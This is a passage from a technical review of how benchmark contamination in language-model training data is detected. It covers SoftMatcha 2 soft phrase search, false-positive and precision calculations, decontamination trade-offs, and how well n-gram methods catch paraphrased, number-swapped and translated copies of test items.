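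In 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia, exact search found "homemade bombs" 107 times. With a similarity threshold of 0.55, SoftMatcha found 1,473 matches in a tenth of a second, including "home-made grenades" and "homemade missiles". Lowering the threshold greatly increases the number of matches. For the query "homemade bomb", Deguchi and colleagues got 381 matches at 0.6, 34,766 at 0.4 and almost 20 million at 0.2, where the matches included "mixing test".

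The method doesn't scale to the largest corpora, because the lists of positions grow with the text. Yoneda and colleagues could not run it in memory on more than 50 billion tokens, and they estimate that a trillion tokens would need 20 terabytes of memory.

### Discarding phrases that never occur

Their own tool, SoftMatcha 2, uses a form of suffix array, which can handle a trillion tokens but looks up only one exact phrase at a time. This brings back the problem of k^n phrases. The program deals with it by building the phrases one word at a time and checking each beginning against the corpus. For the query "olympics gold medal", it works as follows:

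1. It lists the words similar to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
2. It adds each word similar to "gold" to each of these, which gives phrases such as "olympic silver". It looks them up and discards those that never occur.
3. It adds the words similar to "medal" and looks up the results again.

This pruning doesn't lose any matches. If the beginning of a phrase never occurs in the corpus, the whole phrase can't occur either. And if the beginning is already too different from the query, the whole phrase will be too, because adding a word never raises the similarity score.

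The savings are large because most combinations of similar words don't occur in the corpus. With a threshold of 0.5, the first five words of a typical query had about 75,000 candidate phrases, of which only 49 occurred in a sample of 8.6 billion tokens. The program also keeps a table of common word pairs and triples in memory. When the beginning of a candidate phrase occurs 50 times or fewer, the program reads what follows it in the corpus instead of guessing the next word. With all these techniques, each additional word in the query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without them.

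On the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, half of the soft searches took less than 90 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 278. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the text. Queries can be at most 12 tokens long, so auditors have to split most test questions.

### Scoring a match

The original SoftMatcha tests each word separately, so a phrase is as similar to the query as its worst word. Under this rule, "gold medal" and "gold medals" are equally good matches for "silver medal", although the second has two changes. SoftMatcha 2 counts every change, but gives the most weight to the largest:

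similarity = 1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1 − c_i) − 1) + 1)

Here c_i is the cosine between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the match, and β is 10,000. An unchanged word has a cosine of 1 and adds nothing to the sum. If only one word differs, the formula gives that word's cosine.

Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "gold medal" and "bronze medals", with cosines of 0.63 for "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 for "medal" and "medals". The two terms of the sum are 10,000^0.37 − 1 = 29.2 and 10,000^0.15 − 1 = 3.0. Their sum plus 1 is 33.2, whose logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.38, so the similarity is 0.62, compared with 0.63 if both phrases used "medal".

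The formula also makes it possible to read cosines from the published search results in which one word differs:

| Query word | Matched word | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| medalist | medallist | 0.89 |
| gold | silver | 0.85 |
| importance | significance | 0.77 |
| flight | airline | 0.62 |
| homemade | home-made | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the program would accept "silver" for "gold" but reject "home-made" for "homemade".

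For each extra or missing word, the program multiplies the similarity by a factor below 1. The factor depends on the length of the word's vector after a statistical adjustment, so it is close to 1 for words that carry little information. For example, "importance of machine learning" scores 0.85 against "importance of the machine learning". The penalty is smaller in longer queries, so leaving out "the" from a ten-word query would give about 0.92. Llama 2's skip budget doesn't adjust for how much information a word carries or how long the query is.

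### The search of FineWeb-Edu

Yoneda and colleagues used soft search to look for seven benchmarks in FineWeb-Edu. They took 2,564 questions, at most 400 per benchmark, and left out the answers. Following *Infini-gram mini*, they cut each question into overlapping windows and called the question dirty if at least 80% of its windows had a match. Their windows were ten tokens long, and a window matched if the corpus contained a string with a similarity of at least 0.6.

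Exact matching flagged 338 questions, or 13.2%. Soft search flagged 36 more, and the researchers checked all of these by hand. They judged 29 to be real copies, which is a precision of 81%. Their list of verdicts gives these totals:

| Benchmark | Extra questions flagged | Close variants | Number-swapped | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
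| MATH | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPQA and HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 18 | 11 | 7 |

The paper describes two of these copies in detail. The text that matched the MMLU question about direct and alternating current is a close variant that leaves out one "in". The copy of the MATH problem about the sum and difference of two numbers uses different numbers, but it also replaces "and" with "while" and omits one "the", so a search that only replaced numerals with a placeholder would still have hit mismatches at those two places.

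Synonyms played little part in these results. In at least six of the 18 close variants, the matching passage differs from the question only in punctuation, usually a comma. Most of the others differ by a small word such as "a" or by a plural. The clearest synonym match is between an MMLU question about what increases the "likelihood" of burnout and a heading about its "risk". Removing punctuation, as the GPT-3 team did, would have recovered several of the 18 without word vectors.

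Copies with changed numbers are a more distinctive gain. Numerals occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, and the program can match them without a special rule. One MMLU question is whether to flip a fair coin 30 or 300 times to get more than 80% heads, and the corpus has the same question with 60%. The answer to both is 30, so a model that had memorised the copy's answer would also get the test question right.

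Some of the researchers' judgments are debatable. They counted a page about the value of 163/4 as a number-swapped copy of "What is 123 / 8?", but called a worked example on the greatest common divisor of 30 and 56 a false positive for "Find the GCD of 25 and 55." They also accepted a passage about Kennewick Man, an ancient skeleton, as a close variant of a question on archaeological ethics, but the extract they print shares little with the question apart from the long name of a law on Native American graves.

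### The baker copies

The baker item has 28 words and therefore 19 windows of ten words. (SoftMatcha 2 also counts punctuation marks as tokens, but they are left out here.) No window of any of the four altered copies matches exactly. To see what soft search adds, suppose that each changed pair of words has a cosine of 0.7. This is lower than the figure for "importance" and "significance" and higher than the one for "flight" and "airline". The similarity of a window then depends on how many of its words have changed:

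| Changed words in the window | Similarity with cosines of 0.7 | Cosine that each pair needs to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A window passes with two changes and fails with three. The results for the four copies are:

| Copy | Most changes in one window | Windows that pass | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2 | 19 of 19 | yes |
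| Number-swapped | 2 | 19 of 19 | yes |
| Synonyms | 4 | 5 of 19 | no |
| Paraphrase | nearly all words | 0 of 19 | no |

Soft search finds the past-tense and number-swapped copies in full, but misses the copy in which every change is a synonym or near-synonym. Only five of that copy's windows have fewer than three changes.

This result depends on the assumed cosine. At 0.72, windows with three changes also pass, which brings the total to 14 of 19 (74%), below the 80% needed. At 0.75, all 19 pass and the program flags the item. The cosine varies between real pairs, though, and a single pair below 0.6 makes every window that contains it fail. "Earn" and "make" could be such a pair, because each word has only one vector for all its senses, and "make" usually doesn't mean earning money.

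The original SoftMatcha would do better on this copy. It doesn't count how many words have changed, so at the same threshold of 0.6 all 19 windows would pass with cosines of 0.7. But the same leniency lets it match "paris to beijing" with "french wanted china" at 0.59. A language model comparing lists of search results chose the new formula over the old one in 79% of its judgements, though the better formula for ranking search results may not be the better one for finding reworded test items.

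### One word for one word

SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't match a word with a phrase. Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "U.S." and "United States". The paraphrase of the baker item has the same problem, because it replaces 24 with "two dozen". A synonym list can match such pairs if it includes them, as with "dns" and "domain name system". Soft search might also match them by adding up the vectors of neighbouring words, but the researchers warn that this would greatly increase the number of candidates.

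Soft search also requires the words to be in the same order. The natural pair that Yang and colleagues found in MATH has "three-digit positive integers" in one version and "positive 3-digit numbers" in the other. Soft search compares "three-digit" with "positive" and "positive" with "3-digit", although each word has a close counterpart one place away. Deguchi and colleagues suggest trying every order of the query words, which might be practical for short queries. A ten-word window has 3.6 million orders, though they expect a program could avoid checking each one separately.

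A third problem is that words with similar vectors can differ in meaning. "Gold" and "silver" have a higher cosine than "importance" and "significance" because people write about gold and silver medals in almost the same words. Opposites also share contexts, so in Latin, *ante meridiem* (before noon) matches *post meridiem* (after noon), with a cosine of 0.68 between *ante* and *post*. A question about the largest of several numbers could therefore match one about the smallest. In the FineWeb-Edu search, the ARC-Challenge question "Which form of energy can travel through a vacuum?" matched text that includes a question about which form cannot, and the researchers counted it as a close variant.

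### A test with rewritten sentences

The contamination search measured precision but not recall, since nobody knows how many altered copies FineWeb-Edu contains. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring recall. Yoneda and colleagues took 10,000 random documents from FineWeb-Edu and drew 400 sentences of 20 to 50 words from them. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each sentence with new vocabulary and phrasing but the same meaning, details and logical flow. Each method then ranked the documents by their similarity to the rewritten sentence. Precision at 1 is the share of sentences for which the document containing the original sentence ranked first.

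One of the methods was BM25, a standard ranking formula in search engines. It scores a document by the query words it contains, gives rare words more weight, and ignores word order.

| Method | What it searches for | Original document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | exact four-word phrases | 65.5% |
| SoftMatcha | four-word phrases, allowing similar words | 74.5% |
| BM25 | single words | 82.8% |
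| SoftMatcha 2 | four-word phrases, allowing similar, extra or missing words | 84.3% |
| SoftMatcha 2 with more weight for rare phrases | the same | 85.8% |

Accepting similar words clearly helps a phrase search. But BM25, which doesn't match synonyms, came within 1.5 points of SoftMatcha 2, or six sentences out of 400. Rewriting often leaves names, technical terms and other rare words unchanged, and a few of them can be enough to identify a document. The baker paraphrase has few such words.

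The task is also much easier than an audit. The right document was always in the collection, and the program only had to rank it above 9,999 others. In an audit, most questions may have no copy at all, so the program has to decide whether even the best match is good enough. The phrases also had four words instead of ten, and the threshold was 0.35 instead of 0.6. At 0.35, many individual matches are meaningless, since "natural language software" scores 0.446 against "natural language processing". The ranking works because it combines evidence from many phrases. The 84.3% is therefore weak evidence of how many reworded test questions the FineWeb-Edu search would find.

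### Are altered copies rare?

The 29 confirmed copies are 1.1% of the questions tested, and they raise the number of contaminated questions by less than 10%. This may be because people who put test questions on the web usually copy them without rewording, or because soft search finds only the copies closest to the original.

The results support the first explanation for lightly altered copies. The baker calculation suggests that the program can find copies with up to two synonyms in every ten words. If such copies were common on the web, many should appear in the list of 36, but most of the copies there differ only in punctuation, small words or numbers. Some copies with synonyms may be among the 338 questions flagged by exact matching, because a long question can have a changed word and still match in 80% of its windows. In a question of 100 tokens, one change in the middle affects only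 ten of the 91 windows.

The count of 36 does not show how many heavily reworded copies are in the corpus. Even if the corpus contained them, the copy of the baker item with synonyms would probably not be on the list, and the paraphrase certainly would not. Searches that compare embeddings of whole texts can find more distant copies, and their results differ between benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded MBPP tasks in the Olmo 3 data, but they found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in long stories, in the final tuning data or in a 1% sample of the earlier training data.

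The corpus also matters. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages, while a language model wrote the reworded HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca. A model that writes thousands of exercises can reword familiar problems repeatedly, so generated training data could contain many more paraphrases even if web pages contain few.

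## How many false alarms does looser matching cause?

A search that accepts inflected forms, edits or synonyms finds more altered copies, but it also matches more unrelated text. How much this lowers precision depends on the method's error rate and on how many real copies the training data contains.

### Why precision is low when copies are rare

When Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu, exact matching left 2,226 questions unflagged. Suppose that 22 of these (1%) have altered copies in the corpus, and that a looser method finds 60% of them, or 13. The method will also flag some of the 2,204 questions that have no copy. The share of those that it flags is its false-positive rate, and small differences in this rate have a large effect:

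| False-positive rate | Copied questions found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| 5% | 13 | 110 | 11% |

If a method wrongly flags 5% of the clean questions, almost nine in ten of its flags are wrong. An audit using it would report that 5.5% of the questions are contaminated, more than five times the true share. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the audit would report 20 contaminated questions, close to the true 22, but only because seven false positives nearly offset nine missed copies. A rate of 0.3% is realistic for a strict soft search, since seven of the 36 questions that Yoneda and colleagues checked by hand were false positives.

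The general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of questions that have copies, R is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. If 10% of the questions had copies instead of 1%, the method with the 5% rate would have a precision of 57%.

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared sixteen open collections of mathematics problems used for reinforcement learning with six benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of similar problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. Xin had split the pairs into two groups that shared no benchmark questions. A rule based on heavy n-gram overlap had a precision of 70% in the first group, where about 11% of the candidate pairs were real copies, and 18% in the second, where about 4% were. (The 11% and 4% are calculated from the study's other figures.) By the formula above, the lower share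 of copies alone would have reduced precision to about 45%. The rule also had a higher false-positive rate in the second group, 5.6% instead of 1.7%.

The problem is worse for pairs of texts. Spiesberger and colleagues considered about 350 million texts for each test item. A method that wrongly matched one text in a million would produce 350 false pairs per item. Spiesberger and colleagues found only a few real duplicates for the average CodeForces problem, so fewer than one in a hundred of the method's matches would be correct.

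They therefore used embeddings to select up to 100 candidates per item from each dataset, and had a language model judge only those. In a validation on MBPP, the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, an item with 100 unrelated candidates would get four or five false matches on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99%. The 4.5% is rough, because it comes from 20 pairs that the model judged ten times each. Still, a count of items with "at least one duplicate" is very sensitive to small error rates, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model check every flagged pair again.

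### Where false positives come from

Different multiple-choice questions often share the same answer options. Yang and colleagues give an example of two MMLU questions on group theory. One has statements about groups whose order is the square of a prime and about Sylow subgroups, and the other is about normal subgroups of groups of order 42. Both end with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". With the letters A to D, the options make a run of 12 identical words, which contains three 10-grams. A 10-gram search therefore matches the two questions even though they are different problems. A 13-gram search doesn't match them, because the run is one word too short.

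Short questions cause false positives because they contain little text specific to the test. In the *Infini-gram mini* audit, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a list of English sentences. Short equations also cause false positives in soft search, where one numeral can match another. Yoneda and colleagues found that a MATH problem asking for x in 3x + 5 = 29 matched a page about x + 7 = 19. An MMLU-Pro question about a matrix's eigenvalues matched a programming exercise on sorting lists because both contained three short lists of numbers in square brackets.

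Longer matches can come from stock phrases and textbook definitions. An MMLU item that begins "Electrical stimulation of the brain for the treatment of chronic pain" matched a medical report on 48 patients. A question about the mass of a carbon atom with seven neutrons matched the definition of the atomic mass unit, which refers to a carbon atom with six. Yang and colleagues note that large numbers and technical terms also cause overlap. The name "Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act" has 54 characters, so a 50-character window can fit inside it and match any page that contains the name.

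Some test items use text that appears on the web independently of the benchmark, such as SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. Several MMLU-Pro questions quote historical documents, including an old account of telescope observations. The matching text in FineWeb-Edu continues the account past the end of the quotation, so it is probably the document itself and not a copy of the question. Yoneda and colleagues counted this match as contamination, although a stricter auditor might not.

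A search can also match common code that nobody copied from the test. For example, HumanEval includes a task to add up the numbers from 1 to n, which many programmers must have solved without ever seeing the benchmark.

### Number-swapped copies

A search's measured precision can depend heavily on whether number-swapped copies count as true matches, which is disputed. Yoneda and colleagues included 11 of them in their 29 confirmed copies. Counting those 11 as false positives would lower the search's precision from 81% to 50%.

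Xin takes the stricter view. The reviewers had a separate label for problems with the same template but different numbers and a different answer, and the study counts removing them as a mistake. For example, a MATH problem asks for the number of edges of a pyramid with 6 vertices and 6 faces, and FineWeb-Edu has a worked example about a polyhedron with 6 vertices and 8 faces. Yoneda and colleagues called this match leakage, but Xin's reviewers would probably have called it a changed instance, since both are routine exercises on Euler's formula for polyhedra.

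Some problems in GSM8K's own training set match test problems except for their numbers, as in the pair about family ages that Yang and colleagues found. Under the stricter definition, developers don't have to delete these exercises, which the benchmark's designers supplied for training.

### What the errors cost

In an audit, a false positive mainly wastes a reviewer's time. With the error rates in the first table, the reviewer would read either 20 or 123 matches to find the same 13 copied questions. If nobody reviews the matches, false positives inflate the reported contamination rate and shrink the set of clean items, but the auditor can correct both later.

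In decontamination, a false positive deletes useful training text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the trade-off: filtering too aggressively makes a model generalise less well, and filtering too little inflates its scores. Xin measured both sides of it for several rules. The precision and recall below are for the group of pairs with more real copies:

| Rule for removal | Precision | Recall | Problems removed, of 1,673,514 |
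|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or heavy n-gram overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Exact match or an LLM judge's verdict, with fixed thresholds for unjudged pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

Recall here covers only pairs that at least one of the searches had proposed, so copies that all of them missed don't lower any rule's recall. The loosest rule removes twelve times as many problems as the rule with the judge, and its recall is about one point higher. Xin also checked a sample of 80 training problems, five from each collection. The loosest rule would have removed 59 of them, and 52 of those removals would have been wrong. The sample is too small to give a rate for all 16,067.

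Even the loosest rule removes less than 1% of the data. Filters for general training corpora usually remove far less:

- *FLUX* (2026), on a corpus of about 60 billion tokens, reports an n-gram filter with a similarity threshold. It removed 243 of about 62 million documents, or 0.0004%.
- For *K2-Horizon*, the highest rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents, in the examples for fine-tuning on reasoning.
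- *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes a much stricter experiment. The researchers deleted every row of an open web corpus that shared even one 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks. This removed 0.13% of 630 million rows, or about 820,000.

These figures come from different corpora and benchmarks, so the differences are not all due to the matching rules. But they suggest that losing text is seldom a problem in a large web corpus. In the experiment with single 13-grams, the researchers retrained their models on the remaining rows. A method for selecting training data still beat random selection, though its lead fell from 4.13 to 3.40 percentage points, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

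The loss may matter more in small, specialised datasets. The problems that the filter wrongly deletes are the ones most like the test, and these may be the most useful for training the skill that the benchmark measures. Xin trained no models, so the study doesn't show whether deleting them makes a model worse.

A developer can also delete less text by removing matches for fewer benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* searched its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. However, anyone who later tests the models on the other 190 may get inflated scores.

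### Reducing false positives

Several remedies give less weight to text that is not specific to one test item. Nguyen and colleagues delete exam instructions and other stock phrases from their table before the search. The tool for Olmo 3 keeps them but gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the benchmark. A common weight is log(N/d), where N is the number of test items and d is the number that contain the n-gram. Suppose one item in a 1,000-item benchmark has 40 n-grams. Ten come from answer options that 200 items share, and the other 30 appear in no other item. A page that contains only the options matches 25% of the item's n-grams but only 7% of their total weight.

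This weighting does not prevent false alarms from phrases that are rare in the benchmark but common on the web. The name of the law on Native American graves may occur in a single test item and so get the highest weight, although thousands of pages mention it. The filter in *MultiSynt/MT* instead ignores n-grams that occur ten or more times in the corpus. That excludes the name of the law, but it would also exclude a test question that ten websites had copied.

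Another remedy is to search for the question without its answer options, which prevents matches like the one between the two group-theory problems. For short questions, though, the options may be the only distinctive part. When Yoneda and colleagues searched without them, the ARC-Challenge question "Which describes a chemical change?" matched a quiz with the same question but entirely different options, such as a ripening mango instead of acid in the stomach.

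A filter can also require the correct answer to appear near the question or, like the tool for Olmo 3, raise the match's score when it does. This excludes most chance matches and most number-swapped copies, whose answers usually differ. It works poorly when the answer is a single number or letter. A strict requirement would also miss copies without an answer, which made up 30% of the heavily matched items that *Infini-gram mini* reports for the January 2025 crawl.

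The last remedy is to have a person or a language model read each match. This works best after a faster search has narrowed down the candidates. Xin's collections and benchmarks form about 3.3 billion possible pairs, of which the searches kept 21,796. Real copies are much more common among those candidates than among all pairs, so the judge's errors reduce precision less. The judge wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the candidate pairs that were not copies. At that rate, reading every pair would have produced about seven million false matches.

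The judge's 98% precision and recall also apply only if number-swapped copies don't count as contamination, because it had a separate label for variants of a problem, which the rule leaves in the data. Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. Xin's two reviewers initially disagreed on 63 of the 594 pairs, or about one in ten, even though they worked from written definitions and the full text of both problems.

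## Which paraphrases does text matching miss?

Recall is harder to measure than precision because a reviewer can read everything that a search matched, but not the trillions of words in which it matched nothing. Researchers therefore test a search on pairs of texts that they already know to be copies, either because they wrote the copies themselves or because they found them by other means. The measured recall depends heavily on which copies they choose, and in published tests of text matching it ranges from zero to more than 99%.

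### Paraphrases written to avoid detection

The zero comes from 2023, when Yang and colleagues tested detection methods on HumanEval and three MMLU subjects. Each test had 200 pairs of questions: 100 in which one question was a copy of the other, and 100 random pairs. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. It is 1 if a method finds all the copies and makes no false matches, and 0 if it finds no copies at all. Random guessing scores 0.5. A search for shared 10-grams had these scores:

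| Test | Verbatim copies | Reworded copies | Translated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 0.926 | 0 | 0 (Chinese) |
| Sociology | 1 | 0 | 0 (Chinese) |
| US history | 0.816 | 0 | 0 (Chinese) |
| HumanEval | 1 | 0 | 0 (C and JavaScript) |

The lower scores for verbatim copies are probably due to false matches, since a 10-gram search should find all 100 copies. If it did, the F1 of 0.816 in US history means it also matched 45 of the 100 random pairs, and the F1 of 0.926 in algebra means it matched 16.

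The search found none of the reworded copies, but this was almost guaranteed because Yang and colleagues kept only rewrites that a check such as n-gram overlap failed to match. They had a language model rewrite each test item and try again whenever the check found a match. After a set number of failures, the program dropped the item. To avoid long matches, they also changed the format of large numbers, switched between abbreviations and full terms, and considered padding the programs with code that never runs.

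The experiment therefore shows that someone can reword a test set so that a 10-gram search finds none of it, but not how often the search would miss paraphrases that nobody had checked against it. Yang and colleagues don't report how many rewrites failed the check, which would help to estimate this.

Their GSM8K example suggests that a model can easily get below the limit. In the original, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day, and she "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four". In the paraphrase, she "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily". The two problems share at most four words in a row, so even a 5-gram search would miss the paraphrase.

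### Reworded items in existing datasets

Yang and colleagues also looked for reworded test items in datasets that developers already used, with a language model judging the likely matches. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Benchmark | Reworded test items | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
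| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| MATH's own training set | MATH | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN (step-by-step reasoning part) | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |

The sample from The Stack, a collection of public source code, has reworded versions of more HumanEval tasks than any other dataset tested, but it contains 500,000 examples. CodeAlpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, contains only 20,000 and has about 17 times as many reworded tasks relative to its size.

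As far as anyone knows, nobody wrote these texts to avoid being found by a search, yet the printed examples share little wording with the test items. HumanEval has a function that "sums numbers from 1 to n", while CodeAlpaca asks for a summation of all numbers "between 1 to n". The longest run of words the two instructions share is "1 to n". An MMLU question asks what type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. FLAN has "What is the meat in a reuben sandwich?", and the only consecutive words the two questions share are "reuben sandwich".

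These examples show that natural paraphrases can share far too little text with the original for an n-gram search to find them. The counts in the table don't show how often this happens, because some of the other reworded items may still contain long matches.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues tested text matching on natural cases. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach a model enough to solve a test item. They searched Olmo 3's final tuning data and a small sample of its earlier data, and used a language model to judge the closest matches.

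The researchers found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of 468 CodeForces problems and for every MBPP task. CodeForces problems had a few duplicates on average, while MBPP tasks had from tens to about a hundred. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. If the researchers had checked only the closest match for each item, they would have found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems and about 90% of the MBPP tasks.

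They then applied published decontamination methods, along with some standard tools, to the confirmed pairs:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash and 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
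| Tools for finding copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The CodeForces percentages correspond to 1,150 pairs. The best single method removed 75 of them, and the other methods caught 50 more, for a total of 125. Combining the methods therefore removed two-thirds more pairs than the best one alone, but still missed almost nine in ten.

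### What the low figures measure

It would be easy to read these figures as the recall of text matching on paraphrases, but most of the pairs are not paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort all 1,150 CodeForces pairs, and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs, by the form of duplication:

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim restatement | 15.3% | 2.2% |
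| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

A complementary problem might be to count the odd numbers in a list instead of the even ones. One MBPP task is to determine whether two lists share an element, and a more general training exercise is to find all the elements they share.

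Only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs state the same problem, whether in similar words, new words or another language. The rest state different problems, so they could have been written without any copying, and a search for shared wording wouldn't be expected to find them. We therefore can't infer much about how well the search finds reworded questions from its low recall on this broad class of pairs.

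The CodeForces pairs include about 114 paraphrases, which can cover at most 24% of the 468 problems. So most of the problems counted in the prevalence figures as having a semantic duplicate have no confirmed paraphrase in the texts the judge examined.

Spiesberger and colleagues don't report removal rates for each form, but their totals give an upper limit for paraphrases. On MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.57% of the pairs, while paraphrases make up 19.3%. Even if every removed pair was a paraphrase, the methods found at most about 3% of the paraphrases. This estimate assumes that the classified sample, which includes at most five pairs per task, is typical of the rest.

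The limit for CodeForces is much looser. The methods removed 125 pairs, which could have included all 114 paraphrases. But there were also about 176 near-verbatim restatements, and the methods must have missed at least 51 of those. Their recall for restatements and paraphrases together was at most 43%.

### Why even close restatements escape

One CodeForces pair describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. The copy, from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, shortens the text but keeps the names, the rules and the numerical limits. Apart from formulas, the longest run of words in both versions is "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed 5000", which has 12 words, one too few for a 13-gram search to match. The longest shared string has 48 characters, not counting spaces and symbols, which is two too few for the GPT-4 rule.

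The 12-word run is a stock phrase in programming contests, so matching it would have been weak evidence anyway. An 8-gram search would also find "remaining cake whose tastiness is strictly greater than", which is much more specific to this problem. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that longer n-grams miss items on which models have an advantage.

MBPP has the opposite problem, because its tasks are very short. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has ten words and 38 characters without spaces, so it contains no 13-gram or 50-character string. Neither the GPT-3 rule nor the GPT-4 rule could match even a verbatim copy of the question alone. They could match only if the search included the solution, and two programmers seldom write a long stretch of code identically.

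The pairs also come from data that Ai2 had partly decontaminated. According to *Olmo 3*, the team focused its decontamination on data from late in the main training process, because earlier studies suggested that models memorise most near the end. It also filtered the final tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues could not find copies that these filters had already removed, which may be one reason why Olmo 3's own pipeline removed so few of the MBPP pairs.

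Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded copies that a text search finds easily, and Ai2's filters had probably removed many such copies before Spiesberger and colleagues began. Both experiments therefore contain too few of them to show how well a text search would work on an unfiltered corpus.

### Tests in which text matching does well

*OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes training data for reasoning models, is at the other extreme. Its developers tested their filter on data they had contaminated by hand. The filter removes a training question if it shares an n-gram with a test question, or if the two differ by only a few inserted and deleted characters. It missed only 12 of 3,092 contaminated items, a recall of 99.6%, and removed 1.4% of the clean ones. Nearly all the planted items must therefore have kept an n-gram or similar characters from the original, so the test provides little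 evidence about copies that kept neither.

Exact matching and heavy n-gram overlap together found 30% of the known copies in one group of Xin's labelled pairs of mathematics problems, a result between the extremes. The pairs came from existing datasets.

Some searches are meant to reject paraphrases. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking whether a corpus contains a particular text, such as a copyrighted book chapter. The tool samples four-word runs from the text and looks for a document that contains at least five of them in the same order and with nearly the same spacing. Small insertions and deletions don't prevent a match.

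The researchers tested it on three corpora, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples for each. Each positive example contained about half a page from the corpus, with small changes to details such as capitals, hyphens and quotation marks. They made the negative examples by repeatedly editing documents from the corpus until no shared passage was longer than one or two sentences. The edits reordered passages, paraphrased others with a language model, or inserted text such as page headers.

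At the setting that found 99% of the positive examples, the tool's precision was between 98% and 100%, so it flagged at most about 20 of the 1,000 rewritten documents in any corpus. Rejecting paraphrases is a success for copyright, but a developer checking for contamination would count them as missed copies. Many test questions are also only one or two sentences long, so even a verbatim copy could be shorter than the length this experiment treats as a match.

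A more informative experiment would reword the same test items by increasing degrees and measure recall at each step. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA generated more than 10,000 suitable variants of questions from two benchmarks, using 13 kinds of alteration that ranged from character noise and cropping to paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions. However, the main results are for a language model that judged the variants, not for n-gram overlap alone.

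Until someone publishes such figures for text search, the earlier estimate for random word changes is a rough guide to cases between the extremes. By that estimate, if 30% of the words were changed, 8-grams would still find most copies of a 50-word question, but 13-grams would miss most of them.

### Translated copies

The zero that Yang and colleagues found for Chinese copies can be explained without any special selection. An English question and its Chinese translation share almost no words, so an n-gram search can't connect them, and neither stemming nor tolerance for a few edits helps. Translated code is less clear-cut, because a C version of a Python task may keep the English description as a comment, which a search could still match.

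The Olmo 3 data contains naturally occurring examples. One MBPP task is to sort a dictionary by value. Its match in the training data is a single line of Python under a Chinese comment that gives the same instruction and whose only English word is "value". The judge called the tasks equivalent, although the benchmark's solution sorts in descending order and the training example in ascending order.

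Machine translation can produce such copies in large numbers. *MultiSynt/MT* describes a corpus of text in 36 languages. If an English source page contains a test question, it may appear in every translation of that page, and a search for the English wording will miss all of these copies. For their training experiment, the researchers decontaminated the English documents before translation, so that one check covered all the languages. They did not decontaminate the released corpus, so anyone who trains on it has to do this themselves.

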